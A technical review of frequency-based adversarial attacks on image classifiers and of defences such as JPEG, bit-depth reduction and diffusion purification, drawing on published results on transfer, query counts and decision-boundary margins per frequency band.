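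A newer set of transfer results fits this rule in part. Wang, Gao and Xu (2026), in *Season*, computed perturbations on a clean ResNet-50 and used them against eight other networks, with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 and 10 iterations. One of their baselines, MI, is the momentum attack, and another, TI, blurs the gradient before each step. Season itself splits the gradient with a Gaussian filter into a smooth part and the remaining fine detail, rescales the two parts separately, and recombines them. These are the success rates on three of the targets and the average over all eight:

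| Attack | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MI | 90.4% | 29.3% | 45.7% | 63.7% |
| TI (blurred gradient) | 75.2% | 29.3% | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Season with MI | 93.2% | 34.8% | 49.4% | 67.8% |
| Season with TI | 93.0% | 40.4% | 49.1% | 69.0% |

Success was 15 points lower with blurring on ResNet-101, which is closely related to the source network and probably responds to fine detail in much the same way. Blurring made no difference on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. But success was 14 points lower on Swin-T, which is also a transformer, so the difference between convolutional networks and transformers doesn't fully explain the results. Some of the gap may also come from momentum, because MI and TI are separate attacks.

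Season raised success on nearly all the targets by keeping both bands. In a smaller test, splitting and rescaling the gradient alone raised success on ViT-B/16 from 29.9% to 33.9% but barely changed it on ResNet-101. A likely reason is that the ResNet-50 gradient has 1.75 times as much energy in its high frequencies as in its low ones, while the ratio for ViT-B/16 is 0.88. Without rescaling, fine detail dominates the signs of the steps. However, the benefit depends on the source network and the base attack. Across five source networks, average success changed by between -0.6 and +3.6 points.

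*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) suggests that low frequency itself may help attacks transfer. Its attack searches the compressed code of an image generator, and the resulting perturbations transfer strongly between architectures. In a sample of 100 images, they were also much more concentrated at low frequencies than those of the pixel-space baselines. The generator may be responsible for both properties, since it also concentrates the perturbation on the main object. Without a control that changes only the frequencies, the correlation doesn't show that low frequency causes the transfer.

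### Tests on newer networks

In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) compared low-frequency and high-frequency attacks on Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. They ran projected gradient descent, an iterative white-box attack, on 400 multiple-choice questions with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The attack succeeded on 81.25% of the questions without a frequency restriction, 79.0% with low frequencies only and 82.25% with high frequencies only.

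The low-frequency restriction caused a small loss, as expected for an attacker with gradients. The success of the high-frequency attack is harder to reconcile with the four-mask experiment, in which the high mask did clearly worse than the low one. But the gap between the two bands is 13 questions, which could be chance. All three attacks may also have been near their maximum success rate, in which case a smaller perturbation limit would separate them better. The test also had no random mask, so it can't distinguish the effect of frequency from that of dimension.

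Wani and colleagues also tried random noise, which needs no gradient. Low-frequency, high-frequency and full-spectrum noise each changed about half of the model's answers. This would mean that low-frequency noise has no advantage on this model, although it had one in Guo and colleagues' test on a ResNet-50. But the figure of about half looks too high to rely on, because rotating the picture changed only 12% of the same model's answers in the paper's main experiment.

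Other evidence suggests that restricting a white-box attack to low frequencies weakens it less on transformers than on convolutional networks. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed the high frequencies from finished adversarial images. On convolutional networks, the filtered images were hardly more harmful than equally blurred originals. On transformers, the low frequencies alone still lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. However, filtering an unrestricted attack is a weaker test than running a new attack within the low-frequency band, because the unrestricted attack was not optimized to make its low-frequency part work alone.

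### Attacks that mix frequency bands

If the low frequencies are best per dimension but don't hold all of the gradient, an attacker may do better by adding a few well-chosen higher bands. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used this idea in a score-based attack in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*. The attack uses wavelets (short waves localised in space) to split the image into eight bands of equal size. It then changes coefficients in the lowest band and two others, keeping the changes that lower the correct class's score, much as SimBA does.

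They chose the two additional bands by comparing clean images with adversarial ones and looking for the lowest cosine similarity. This is a questionable criterion. A band that contains little of the original image will have a low similarity even when the perturbation in it is small. The lowest band had an average similarity of 0.9996, so by this measure it looks almost untouched, yet it turned out to be the best single band to attack. The results are for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10:

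| Bands searched | Success | Median queries | ℓ2 norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest band | 95.5% | 153 | 1.79 |
| First additional band | 63.7% | 251 | 2.20 |
| Second additional band | 82.2% | 192 | 1.94 |
| Both additional bands | 90.7% | 198 | 2.42 |
| All three | 99.5% | 180 | 2.35 |

The single-band results agree with the four-mask experiment. Among bands of equal size, attacks restricted to the lowest succeeded most often, needed the fewest queries and produced the smallest perturbations. Adding the other two bands raised the success rate by four percentage points but increased the median number of queries.

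The three-band attack's improvement may come from its larger number of dimensions. The attack uses each coefficient only once, and the lowest band of a CIFAR-10 image has about 384 of them, so an attack confined to that band can run out. Three bands provide three times as many. The comparison lacks a control that uses a low-frequency region of the same total size. On ImageNet, the three-band attack needed a median of 184 queries on a ResNet-50, compared with 349 for SimBA, but its perturbations were much larger, with an average norm of 12.9 against 4.7.

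An attacker could instead choose the bands to which a particular network is most sensitive. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* measured sensitivity by adding noise to one block-DCT frequency at a time. On three networks, sensitivity generally fell from low to high frequencies, but with several peaks. DPAttack usually starts from a perturbation that follows the clean image's variation. Starting from a network's peaks instead worked only slightly better on that network and much worse on others. A gradual preference for low frequencies therefore seems safer than a precise choice of bands when the attacker doesn't know the target.

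In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) do not choose a frequency band, because they consider it still unclear which frequencies an attack should use. They describe the perturbation with a Gabor frame, a large set of overlapping wave patches that each have a position, frequency and orientation. Their white-box attack limits a weighted sum over these patches instead of the largest pixel change. On ordinary ImageNet networks, its perturbations transferred to other networks 74.5% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for an attack that uses Fourier frequencies and 33.6% for AutoAttack.

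The attacks behind these rates had different limits on perturbation size. The Gabor limit restricted perturbations to an ellipsoid, while the other two attacks had an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. Kouni and colleagues matched the two sets by volume, but in 150,528 dimensions, volume barely limits how large a perturbation can be along the most effective directions. An ellipsoid could be stretched tenfold along 2,352 axes, the number in the low-frequency subspace at r = 1/8, and keep the same volume if its other axes shrank by less than 4%. Much of the higher transfer rate could therefore come from larger perturbations in a few effective directions.

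## Why do low-frequency perturbations survive denoising defences?

A purification defence cleans each image before passing it to the classifier. Together, the cleaner and the classifier have their own decision boundary. Most cleaners remove fine detail, which moves that boundary away from the image in high-frequency directions but barely moves it in low-frequency ones.

Under the flat-boundary model, filtering can help only to a limited extent. Suppose a filter deletes everything outside the r = 1/8 subspace and leaves everything inside it unchanged. Only the low-frequency part of the gradient still matters, so the full margin grows by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2, for α between 0.40 and 0.20, until it equals the margin inside the subspace. The margin inside the subspace does not change. Real filters remove less, because removing all detail finer than 17 pixels would badly blur a photograph.

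### JPEG compression

JPEG divides each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, takes the DCT of each block, and rounds each of the 64 coefficients to a multiple of a fixed interval listed in a quantisation table. At quality 75, the standard table for the brightness channel has intervals of 5 to 8 for the nine lowest-frequency coefficients and up to 61 for the high-frequency ones.

Suppose an attacker adds one wave with a coefficient of 16 to a block, on the scale where brightness runs from 0 to 255. Whichever wave it is, it changes the pixels by 2 brightness levels (root mean square). If the coefficient was zero before, JPEG turns it into this:

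| Frequency down and across | Rounding interval | Coefficient after JPEG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 (flat) | 8 | 16 |
| 1, 1 | 6 | 18 |
| 3, 3 | 15 | 15 |
| 4, 4 | 34 | 0 |
| 7, 7 (finest) | 50 | 0 |

In photographs, the low-frequency coefficients are rarely zero, but rounding can alter the attacker's change by at most one rounding interval, and the intervals for these coefficients are short. The finest wave at r = 1/8 repeats every 17 pixels, so a block contains only about half a cycle, and most of the wave's energy falls on the few lowest coefficients.

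An unrestricted perturbation with an MSE of 0.001 changes every coefficient by about 8. In 43 of the 64 positions the interval is longer than 16, so a zero coefficient changed by 8 is rounded back to zero.

### Bit-depth reduction

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value separately, so it is not a frequency filter. With 3 bits, it leaves only 8 values per colour channel, about 36 brightness levels apart. Most small changes to a pixel disappear in the rounding, but a few push the pixel across a rounding threshold and become jumps of about 36 levels.

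Smooth perturbations survive because they change neighbouring pixels together. Suppose a smooth perturbation raises a patch of the image by 4 levels, and the patch has enough texture to spread its pixel values evenly between thresholds. About 11% of the pixels then jump up by 36 levels, so the patch's average still rises by 4, and a network that combines neighbouring pixels can respond to that rise. Fine noise pushes some pixels up and others down, so its jumps largely cancel. In a patch of uniform colour, a small smooth change either vanishes or moves the whole patch by 36 levels.

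The jumps also add a rounding error that spreads over all frequencies. By a rough calculation, this error is about 13 levels in each DCT coefficient of the whole picture for a perturbation with an MSE of 0.001. An unrestricted perturbation has coefficients of about 8 levels, smaller than the error. At r = 1/8, the same energy is concentrated in 1/64 of the coefficients, so each is about 64 levels.

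Rounding particularly hinders an attack that advances by small random steps. Under the flat-boundary model, the unrestricted boundary attack, when it is close to the original image at a distance of 12.27, can only take noise steps with a norm of about 0.2, or 0.13 of a brightness level per pixel value. Such a step pushes only about 0.3% of the pixel values across a rounding threshold, but each of those jumps by 36 levels, so the step that reaches the network has a norm of about 3. Nearly all of that change depends on how close the pixel values happened to be to a threshold. The attacker therefore keeps steps that succeeded through chance rounding, and these do not add up to progress towards the original image.

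The low-frequency version takes steps with a norm of about 2.5 at the same distance. The intended movement towards or away from the boundary is then roughly as large as the random movement from rounding, so the label still gives useful information about the step.

### Guo and colleagues' test

Guo and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 behind each of these two defences, with JPEG quality set to 75 and bit depth to 3. They used the boundary attack, which starts from an image the network misclassifies and moves it towards the original. To avoid inflating the success rate, they chose 1,000 ImageNet images that the network still classified correctly after the defence had processed them.

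The ordinary attack made no progress against either defence. The low-frequency attack reduced the average MSE to about 0.001 after 30,000 queries, without knowing which defence was in place. The defences still slowed it a great deal. On the undefended network, the low-frequency attack took a median of 1,128 queries to reach an MSE of 0.001, and it needed fewer than 3,000 to match what the ordinary attack achieved in 30,000.

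Filtering alone would not stop the ordinary attack completely. In the flat-boundary model, even the extreme filter described above multiplies that attack's queries by only 1/α, or 2.5 to 5. The attack's median number of queries on the undefended network was 4,020, so 30,000 should have been enough for many images. Rounding is a better explanation, and it applies to JPEG too, because a step that changes each coefficient by 0.13 is tiny next to rounding intervals of 5 or more. But the problem is mild at large distances and worsens as the attack closes in, so it explains a late stall better than a failure from the start.

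### The best defences of 2017

Sharma and colleagues tested the four top-placed defences from the NeurIPS 2017 competition. Each of the four teams had put a preprocessor in front of a group of classifiers that included the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet. For the test, Sharma and colleagues put each preprocessor in front of that one network:

- The winning defence used a trained denoiser. Its training penalised differences between the classifier's outputs on the clean image and on the denoised one.
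- The runner-up resized the image at random and padded it at random.
- The third-placed team sheared, shifted, zoomed and rotated the image.
- The fourth used median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.

A median filter passes smooth perturbations because raising every pixel in a neighbourhood by the same amount raises the median by that amount. The filter does reduce independent noise, shrinking it to about 40% of its size on a flat 3 × 3 patch.

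Resizing, shifting and rotating instead move the perturbation relative to the grid on which the network samples the image. A shift of one pixel turns a wave with a period of 2 pixels into its negative, while a wave with a period of 17 pixels still has a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the original.

The attacker computed the perturbations on the network without its preprocessor, then applied them to the same network with the preprocessor in place. Averaged over the four defences, low-frequency perturbations succeeded far more often than unrestricted ones in both untargeted settings and in the targeted one. Against the winning denoiser, they succeeded exactly as often as against the network with no preprocessor, even in targeted attacks. The preprocessors gave almost no extra protection when the perturbations came from a different network.

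The denoiser probably fails because it trains on ordinary attacks, which produce mostly fine noise, and so learns to remove fine noise. A faint change in shading also looks like something that could belong in a photograph. At the competition's limit of 16/255, though, the changes were not that faint. Sharma and colleagues note that people can see the low-frequency perturbations at this limit but not the unrestricted ones.

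Neither attack in this test took the preprocessor into account, so the test measures which perturbations happen to survive. An attacker who knows the preprocessor can do better by optimising through it. If the preprocessor has no useful gradient, as with JPEG's rounding, the attacker runs the image through the real preprocessor but computes gradients as if it had left the image unchanged. This technique, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), works when the defence alters images only slightly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) examined how several preprocessors respond to clean images and found that averaging, Gaussian blurring and JPEG all leave them almost unchanged. An attacker with gradients therefore doesn't need low frequencies to get past these older filters. Preprocessors based on diffusion models alter images much more, and BPDA is much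 less effective against them.

### How diffusion purification works

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise in many small steps. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses one as a cleaner. It first mixes the input image x with noise ε,

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

where a_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the time t increases. It stops at a moderate t and runs the model's denoising steps back to t = 0. The hope is that the noise drowns the perturbation and that the model then restores only what belongs in a natural image.

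Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, analysed this process with the Fourier transform. The signal-to-noise ratio at frequency (u, v) is

$$\text{SNR}_t(u,v) = \frac{\sqrt{a_t}\,|X(u,v)|}{\sqrt{1-a_t}\,|E(u,v)|}$$

where X and E are the transforms of the image and the noise. They prove that the noise damages every frequency and that the damage grows with t. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies on average, while a photograph is much weaker at high ones, so the ratio falls below 1 there first.

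A denoiser has to fill in the parts of an image that the noise has hidden, but it can mostly keep the parts that are much stronger than the noise. The best linear denoiser multiplies each coefficient by S²/(S² + N²), where S is the coefficient's typical size in natural images and N is the size of the noise. At t = 0.15, a common setting for ImageNet, N is about 66 brightness levels with the usual noise schedule. A low-frequency coefficient with a typical size of 660 then keeps 99% of its value, as does any perturbation added to it, while a high-frequency coefficient with a typical size of 6.6 keeps 1%. A diffusion model is nonlinear and captures far more of the structure of photographs, but it also has difficulty distinguishing a smooth perturbation from the picture's own shading.

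Adding more noise doesn't solve the problem, because it destroys the picture as well. Pei and colleagues tested DiffPure on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. Robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the system still classifies correctly, rose from 40.6% at a noise level of t = 0.2 to 48.2% at t = 0.3, then fell to 41.7% at t = 0.4. Accuracy on clean images dropped from 74.0% to 61.7% over the same range.

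Their own defence, FreqPure, relies on their finding that, across several models, attacks and perturbation sizes, the damage ordinary attacks do to an image's Fourier coefficients tends to rise with frequency. At every denoising step, FreqPure copies the input's low-frequency amplitudes back into the image and keeps the low-frequency phases (the positions of the waves) within a set range of the input's. It reached a robust accuracy of 59.8% in the same ImageNet test. But if the perturbation is in the low frequencies, FreqPure copies part of it back too. The main tests include no attack restricted to low frequencies, so this weakness is still a prediction.

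Diffusion purification can remove some perturbations that contain low frequencies. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, attacked ImageNet classifiers by changing Fourier amplitudes, phases, pixel values or combinations of them. On a ResNet-50, the perturbations were mostly high-frequency, and purification raised average accuracy from 7.5% to 65.6%. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, they were mainly middle- and low-frequency, yet purification raised accuracy from 0.9% to 74.7%, close to the system's 76.0% accuracy on purified clean images.

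The attacks seem to have targeted the classifiers alone and heavily penalised the size of the perturbation. Such an attack stops just past the decision boundary, where a small disturbance in almost any direction can bring the image back. A low-frequency perturbation can therefore survive a diffusion model only if it also pushes the image some distance past the boundary or is designed to account for the purifier.

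### DiffBreak

Diffusion purifiers looked strong at first. The original DiffPure paper reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). Attackers struggled to compute gradients through hundreds of denoising steps, and the fresh noise in every run made those gradients unreliable. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) saved memory by recomputing the process one segment at a time and added a loss at intermediate steps. It lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20% compared with earlier attacks.

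In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in the gradient code of earlier attacks, including DiffAttack. They also objected that most tests purified the final image only once, even though another draw of noise might change the label. After they corrected the gradients, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard ℓ∞ attack was 17.2% when one wrong label among ten purified copies counted as a failure, and 39.5% when the system took a majority vote among the ten.

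The vote helps because it averages out the randomness, and randomness may provide most of these systems' protection. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) argues that diffusion purifiers mainly prevent the attacker from finding an effective direction and are poor at removing perturbations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* similarly found that purification rarely restores the network's original response.

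Kassis and colleagues used low-frequency perturbations to defeat the vote. They reasoned that the purifier's noise easily masks large changes to individual pixels, while coordinated changes to many neighbouring pixels survive most draws of the noise. Their attack adds a perturbation to the image and passes the result through a chain of smoothing filters. It optimises the perturbation together with separate filter weights for each pixel, using gradients through the whole purifier. The attack limits LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that compares two images through the features of a neural network, rather than a norm.

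The table shows robust accuracy under majority voting, on 256 images per dataset. GDMP is a diffusion purifier that uses the input image to guide each denoising step. DeiT-S is a vision transformer.

| Purifier and classifier | Dataset | Standard ℓ∞ attack | Low-frequency attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffPure, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 39.5% | 3.1% |
| GDMP, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 16.8% | 0.4% |
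| DiffPure, WideResNet-50-2 | ImageNet | 29.7% | 0.0% |
| DiffPure, DeiT-S | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| GDMP, DeiT-S | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.4% |

On CIFAR-10 the low-frequency attack also faced a harder vote, among 128 copies instead of 10.

The low-frequency attack in this comparison has both smoother perturbations and a different kind of budget. An LPIPS limit may allow a much larger ℓ2 norm than an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 or 4/255. We therefore can't tell from the table how much of the extra success comes from smoothness, and the table doesn't include distances to the decision boundary. StAdv, an older attack that warps the image and also has no norm limit, is a partial control. Kassis and colleagues report that it could not defeat the vote without visible distortion. A looser budget alone is therefore not always enough, but an LPIPS-limited attack without the smoothing filters would have been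 a closer control. The filters also differ from a DCT mask because their weights vary from pixel to pixel, which can leave sharp edges in place.

### Purifiers that withstood the attack

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, ran the same low-frequency attack against a different kind of purifier. Their method treats the image itself as the thing to optimise. At every iteration it adds noise to the current image at two or more strengths and denoises each copy. The strong-noise estimate u_c keeps the broad structure and loses detail, while the weak-noise estimate u_f keeps detail but may also keep part of the perturbation. With two strengths, the method moves the image towards

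$$u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c)$$

where γ controls how much detail returns. Their earlier method, AAOpt, uses one noise strength at a time but adds a learned model of what adversarial perturbations look like. TARO-2-AA combines the two.

These are the results on CIFAR-10, with 64 images and three trials. In the direct attack the attacker optimised against the purifier in question, and in the transfer attack against a version of DiffPure:

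| Purifier | Direct attack | Transfer attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-step denoising | 0.0% | not tested |
| DiffPure | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AAOpt | 85.4% | 93.2% |
| TARO-2-AA | 90.1% | 94.7% |

With so few images, the gap of about five points between AAOpt and TARO-2-AA could be due to chance, but both differ from DiffPure by far too much for chance to explain.

The learned model of perturbations may be essential to this result, but Wesego and Rooshenas did not test TARO without it against the low-frequency attack. In their other tests, plain TARO-2 kept 88.3% robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack but only 69.2% under an ℓ2 attack, which they attribute to ℓ2 perturbations being smoother and more spread out. Adding the learned model raised the ℓ2 figure to 88.2%, and a penalty on disagreement between the denoised copies did about as well, at 89.0%.

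Wesego and Rooshenas tested their defences against attackers who know how they work. Their main attack approximates the gradient with a single step through the purifier. They also ran a stronger attack, AutoAttack, on 128 images, computing the gradient through the full optimisation and averaging over its randomness. Under this attack, plain TARO-2 kept only 71.1% accuracy, while AAOpt kept 85.5% and TARO-2-AA 87.5%. They also checked that a shortcut in the method, which treats the target as fixed during each update, was not hiding gradients from the attacker. Removing it lowered accuracy by between one and two points.

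These are serious checks, but they come from the inventors of both defences, and earlier purifiers lost most of their reported robustness when outsiders attacked them. MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide, had a reported robust accuracy of 92.7% on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues found that the original tests had left out the gradient through the guidance. With that gradient included, robust accuracy fell to 25.8% under majority voting, and to 2.7% when a single misclassified copy counted as a failure.

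The TARO results also call for caution, because optimising directly against AAOpt or TARO-2-AA lowered accuracy by only five to eight points more than transferring perturbations from DiffPure. Either few effective smooth perturbations exist within the LPIPS limit, or the attack could not find them. The attack averaged over 20 random runs of the purifier, whereas Kassis and colleagues used 128 on CIFAR-10. A more specialised attack would use more runs and shape its perturbations so that the learned model fails to recognise them.

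A defence's measured accuracy also depends on how long the attack runs. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested diffusion purifiers on web pages that AI agents read, using attacks that differentiate through the whole defence. Extending the attack to 180 iterations and adding a restart lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15. Wesego and Rooshenas ran their low-frequency attack for 100 steps, and it required so much computation that they tested it on only 64 images.

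## How far away is the decision boundary at each frequency?

Most of the evidence so far consists of success rates and query counts, which depend on the attacker's budget and method as well as the distance from the image to the decision boundary. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) measured that distance more directly by searching for the shortest label-changing perturbation in one frequency band at a time.

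### Why a success rate is an indirect measure

A success rate is the share of images for which an attack found a perturbation within the budget ε. A published success rate is one point on the curve of success rate against ε. The curve describes the distances the attack found, each of which is only an upper bound on the true distance to the boundary.

The choice of budget can change a comparison, because curves of accuracy against budget can cross. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 defended CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under attack. Varying the ℓ2 budget moved 17 of them by at least five places in the ranking. The order of two frequency bands could also change with the budget.

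The optimiser matters as much as the budget. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks, giving each a score that reaches 100% if the attack finds the shortest known perturbation for every image. On ImageNet under the ℓ2 norm, one library's version of the APGD attack scored 95.9%, while the original code scored 36.2%. The two versions maximised different loss functions by default. Query limits can also lower the score. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), APGD's score fell from 90.9% to about 26% in a library that restarted the attack five times and so reached the limit of 2,000 passes through the network.

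Comparisons between frequency bands have two further problems. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the sign step moves part of the perturbation into other bands. A band with more coefficients also gives the attacker more directions to choose from. If "low" means the lower half of the frequencies on each axis, the low band has only a quarter of the coefficients.

### Measuring the margin in one band

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues avoided both problems by using the ℓ2 norm and bands of equal size. They estimated the margin in a subspace S by restricting DeepFool, an existing white-box attack, to S.

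DeepFool treats the boundary as flat, moves to where it should be, and repeats the calculation from there. Let g_k be the correct class's score minus the score of a rival class k, and let w_k be the gradient of g_k. Inside S, the flat-boundary formula puts the boundary with class k at a distance of g_k/‖P_S w_k‖. The attack picks the class for which this is smallest and takes the step

$$\delta = -\,\frac{g_k}{\lVert P_S w_k\rVert^2}\;P_S w_k$$

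The attack stopped when the label changed. It could push pixel values below black or above white because the aim was to measure a distance, not to make a usable picture.

The subspaces were square blocks of DCT coefficients along the diagonal of the coefficient grid, from the lowest frequencies to the highest. On ImageNet, each block covered 16 × 16 frequencies, so 14 blocks spanned the diagonal. The first block contained waves with periods of about 30 pixels or more along each axis, and the last contained waves with periods of about 2 pixels.

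### A test with a known answer

Nobody knows in advance which directions in a photograph separate the classes, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data. In each 100-dimensional data point, one direction held the class label and the other 99 held random noise with a standard deviation of 1. They randomly rotated the data to hide the informative direction from the network. The network had ten hidden layers of 500 units and learned to classify every test point correctly.

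They measured margins for 1,000 points, and did the same for logistic regression, whose boundary is flat by construction. The table gives the medians:

| Where the perturbation may lie | Dimensions | Neural network | Logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The informative direction | 1 | 2.50 | 2.49 |
| A random subspace | 3 | 27.9 | 12.1 |
| A random subspace orthogonal to the informative direction | 3 | 102 | 193 |
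| Everything orthogonal to the informative direction | 99 | 12.4 | 38.3 |

The method easily finds the informative direction, but the result depends on the choice of axes. The random subspace has a much smaller margin than the orthogonal one because it overlaps slightly with the informative direction. If every axis mixed informative and uninformative directions, all the margins would be moderately large and the difference between them would disappear.

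For a flat boundary, the random-subspace law predicts a margin of 2.5 × √(100/3) ≈ 14.4 in the random subspace. Logistic regression's margin is close to this. The network's margin is 27.9, about twice the prediction, which could be chance because the three directions were drawn only once. The spread of the network's margins is harder to explain by chance. The 95th percentile is 1.9 times the 5th along the informative direction and 4.7 times the 5th in the random subspace. A flat boundary would give the same ratio in both, so the network's boundary must bend at these distances.

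The last row of the table also weakens the claim that the network is insensitive to noise directions. A perturbation of length 12.4 across all 99 noise directions is enough to reach the decision boundary, and the noise in a typical data point already has a length of about 9.9. Some sensitivity is unavoidable with a finite training set. For a linear classifier trained with one gradient step on N examples, the weight on the informative direction grows as N and the weight on each noise direction grows as √N, so the noise weights become relatively small but never vanish.

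### Margins on real images

On real images, the margins depended strongly on frequency for two of the three datasets:

| Dataset and network | Block size | Share of all coefficients | Expected growth in a random subspace | Measured margins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, LeNet | 8 × 8 | 8.2% | 3.5 times | Small at low frequencies, large at high |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 8 × 8 | 6.3% | 4 times | Nearly even |
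| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 16 × 16 | 0.5% | 14 times | Small at low frequencies, large at high |

The fourth column gives the margin relative to the full margin, calculated from the random-subspace law. Other architectures showed similar trends on each dataset, and margins were nearly the same for training and test images.

All the blocks for a dataset have the same number of dimensions, so block size cannot explain the differences. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) presents a further control for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with blocks from a random orthonormal basis instead of the DCT. The margins were then about the same in every block, so the contrast on MNIST depends on sorting directions by frequency.

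The even margins on CIFAR-10 help explain why SimBA needed no fewer queries there with the DCT basis. If every block has the same margin, the low-frequency block captures no more of the gradient than a random subspace of the same size, and the gain αd/m is about 1. The wavelet attack fits this explanation less well, because it did best in the lowest band on CIFAR-10. The margins there may rise modestly with frequency, enough to affect the attack's success rate but little compared with the steep rises on MNIST and ImageNet.

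Other groups found a similar contrast between datasets. Maiya and colleagues restricted a white-box attack to one frequency at a time, and it succeeded more often at high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and at low frequencies on ImageNet. When they shrank the ImageNet images and retrained, the network's gradients kept the same pattern, so image size alone probably doesn't cause the difference. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that CIFAR-10 networks are sensitive to both low- and high-frequency perturbations, while networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, are much more vulnerable to low-frequency ones.

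### Swapping low and high frequencies

These margins could come from the training images or from the network itself, since convolution and pooling might favour smooth patterns whatever the data. To find out which, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained new networks on images with their frequencies reversed. They took the DCT of each image, flipped the coefficient grid horizontally and vertically, which swapped the coefficients of the smoothest and finest waves, and then inverted the transform.

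The swap loses no information and preserves the distance between any two images, because it only relabels perpendicular axes. If a learning method had no built-in preference for any direction, its margins on the swapped images would be exactly the original margins in reverse order of frequency.

On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins reversed, becoming small at high frequencies and large at low ones, though the reversal was not exact. On CIFAR-10, the reversal was barely visible because the margins were already nearly even across frequencies. The networks could still learn the frequency-swapped images, although ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.15% to 68.12%.

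So the data largely determine which frequencies have small margins. The mirroring is imperfect, which may reflect an effect of the architecture or differences in training. The ordinary ImageNet network was pretrained, while the swapped version was trained with its own settings and stopped at epoch 68 of a planned 90.

### Removing the high frequencies

The second intervention used CIFAR-10, where networks have fairly small margins at every frequency. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained on images that kept only the lowest 16 × 16 DCT frequencies, a quarter of the coefficients. The margins at high frequencies became very large. In the highest block, 95% of test images needed a perturbation longer than about 5 to reach the decision boundary. A perturbation of length 5 spread evenly over the image would change every pixel value by about 23 brightness steps.

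The table gives each network's accuracy on original and stripped test images:

| Network | Trained on originals, tested on originals | Trained on originals, tested on stripped | Trained on stripped, tested on originals | Trained on stripped, tested on stripped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-19 | 89.39% | 61.40% | 85.16% | 84.81% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.05% | 46.99% | 85.47% | 84.77% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 27.45% | 89.67% | 88.51% |

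Training without high frequencies lowered accuracy on the original images by about 3 points for the DenseNet and by 4 to 5 points for the other two networks. All three were slightly more accurate on the original images than on images with the high frequencies removed, like those they had trained on. They had therefore become nearly, but not completely, insensitive to high frequencies.

The normally trained DenseNet scored 27.45% on stripped images. Stripping an image moves it in a purely high-frequency direction, and that move crossed a decision boundary for at least 65% of the test images, compared with at least 28% for VGG-19. The networks differ this much even though their margins follow similar trends, because stripping moves each image a single distance in a single direction, while the margin is the shortest distance to the boundary along any direction in a frequency band.

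A network can also lose and regain these boundaries. In another experiment, a DenseNet trained on a mixture of low-frequency and high-frequency versions of CIFAR-10 reached 86.59% accuracy on the low-frequency images and 57.29% on the high-frequency ones. After 30 more epochs on the low-frequency images alone, its margins at high frequencies were very large, and its accuracy on high-frequency images fell to 10.01%, which is chance level. Another 30 epochs on the mixture restored the small margins and raised that accuracy to 59.11%. The high-frequency boundaries disappeared when the training data no longer included high-frequency images, even though they had not hurt the classification of low-frequency images.

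### Do boundaries form only where the classes differ?

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that networks create boundaries only along directions where they find features that separate the training classes, and become roughly insensitive along the rest. The interventions give this causal support. Changing only the CIFAR-10 images changed the margins, so neither the architecture nor the training algorithm can be the whole explanation.

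But a network may not use a direction even if it separates the classes. Networks trained on MNIST normally have large margins at high frequencies. Yet when Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the lowest 14 × 14 frequencies from the images, a ResNet-18 trained on the filtered images still reached 98.71% accuracy, so the high frequencies contain enough information to tell the digits apart.

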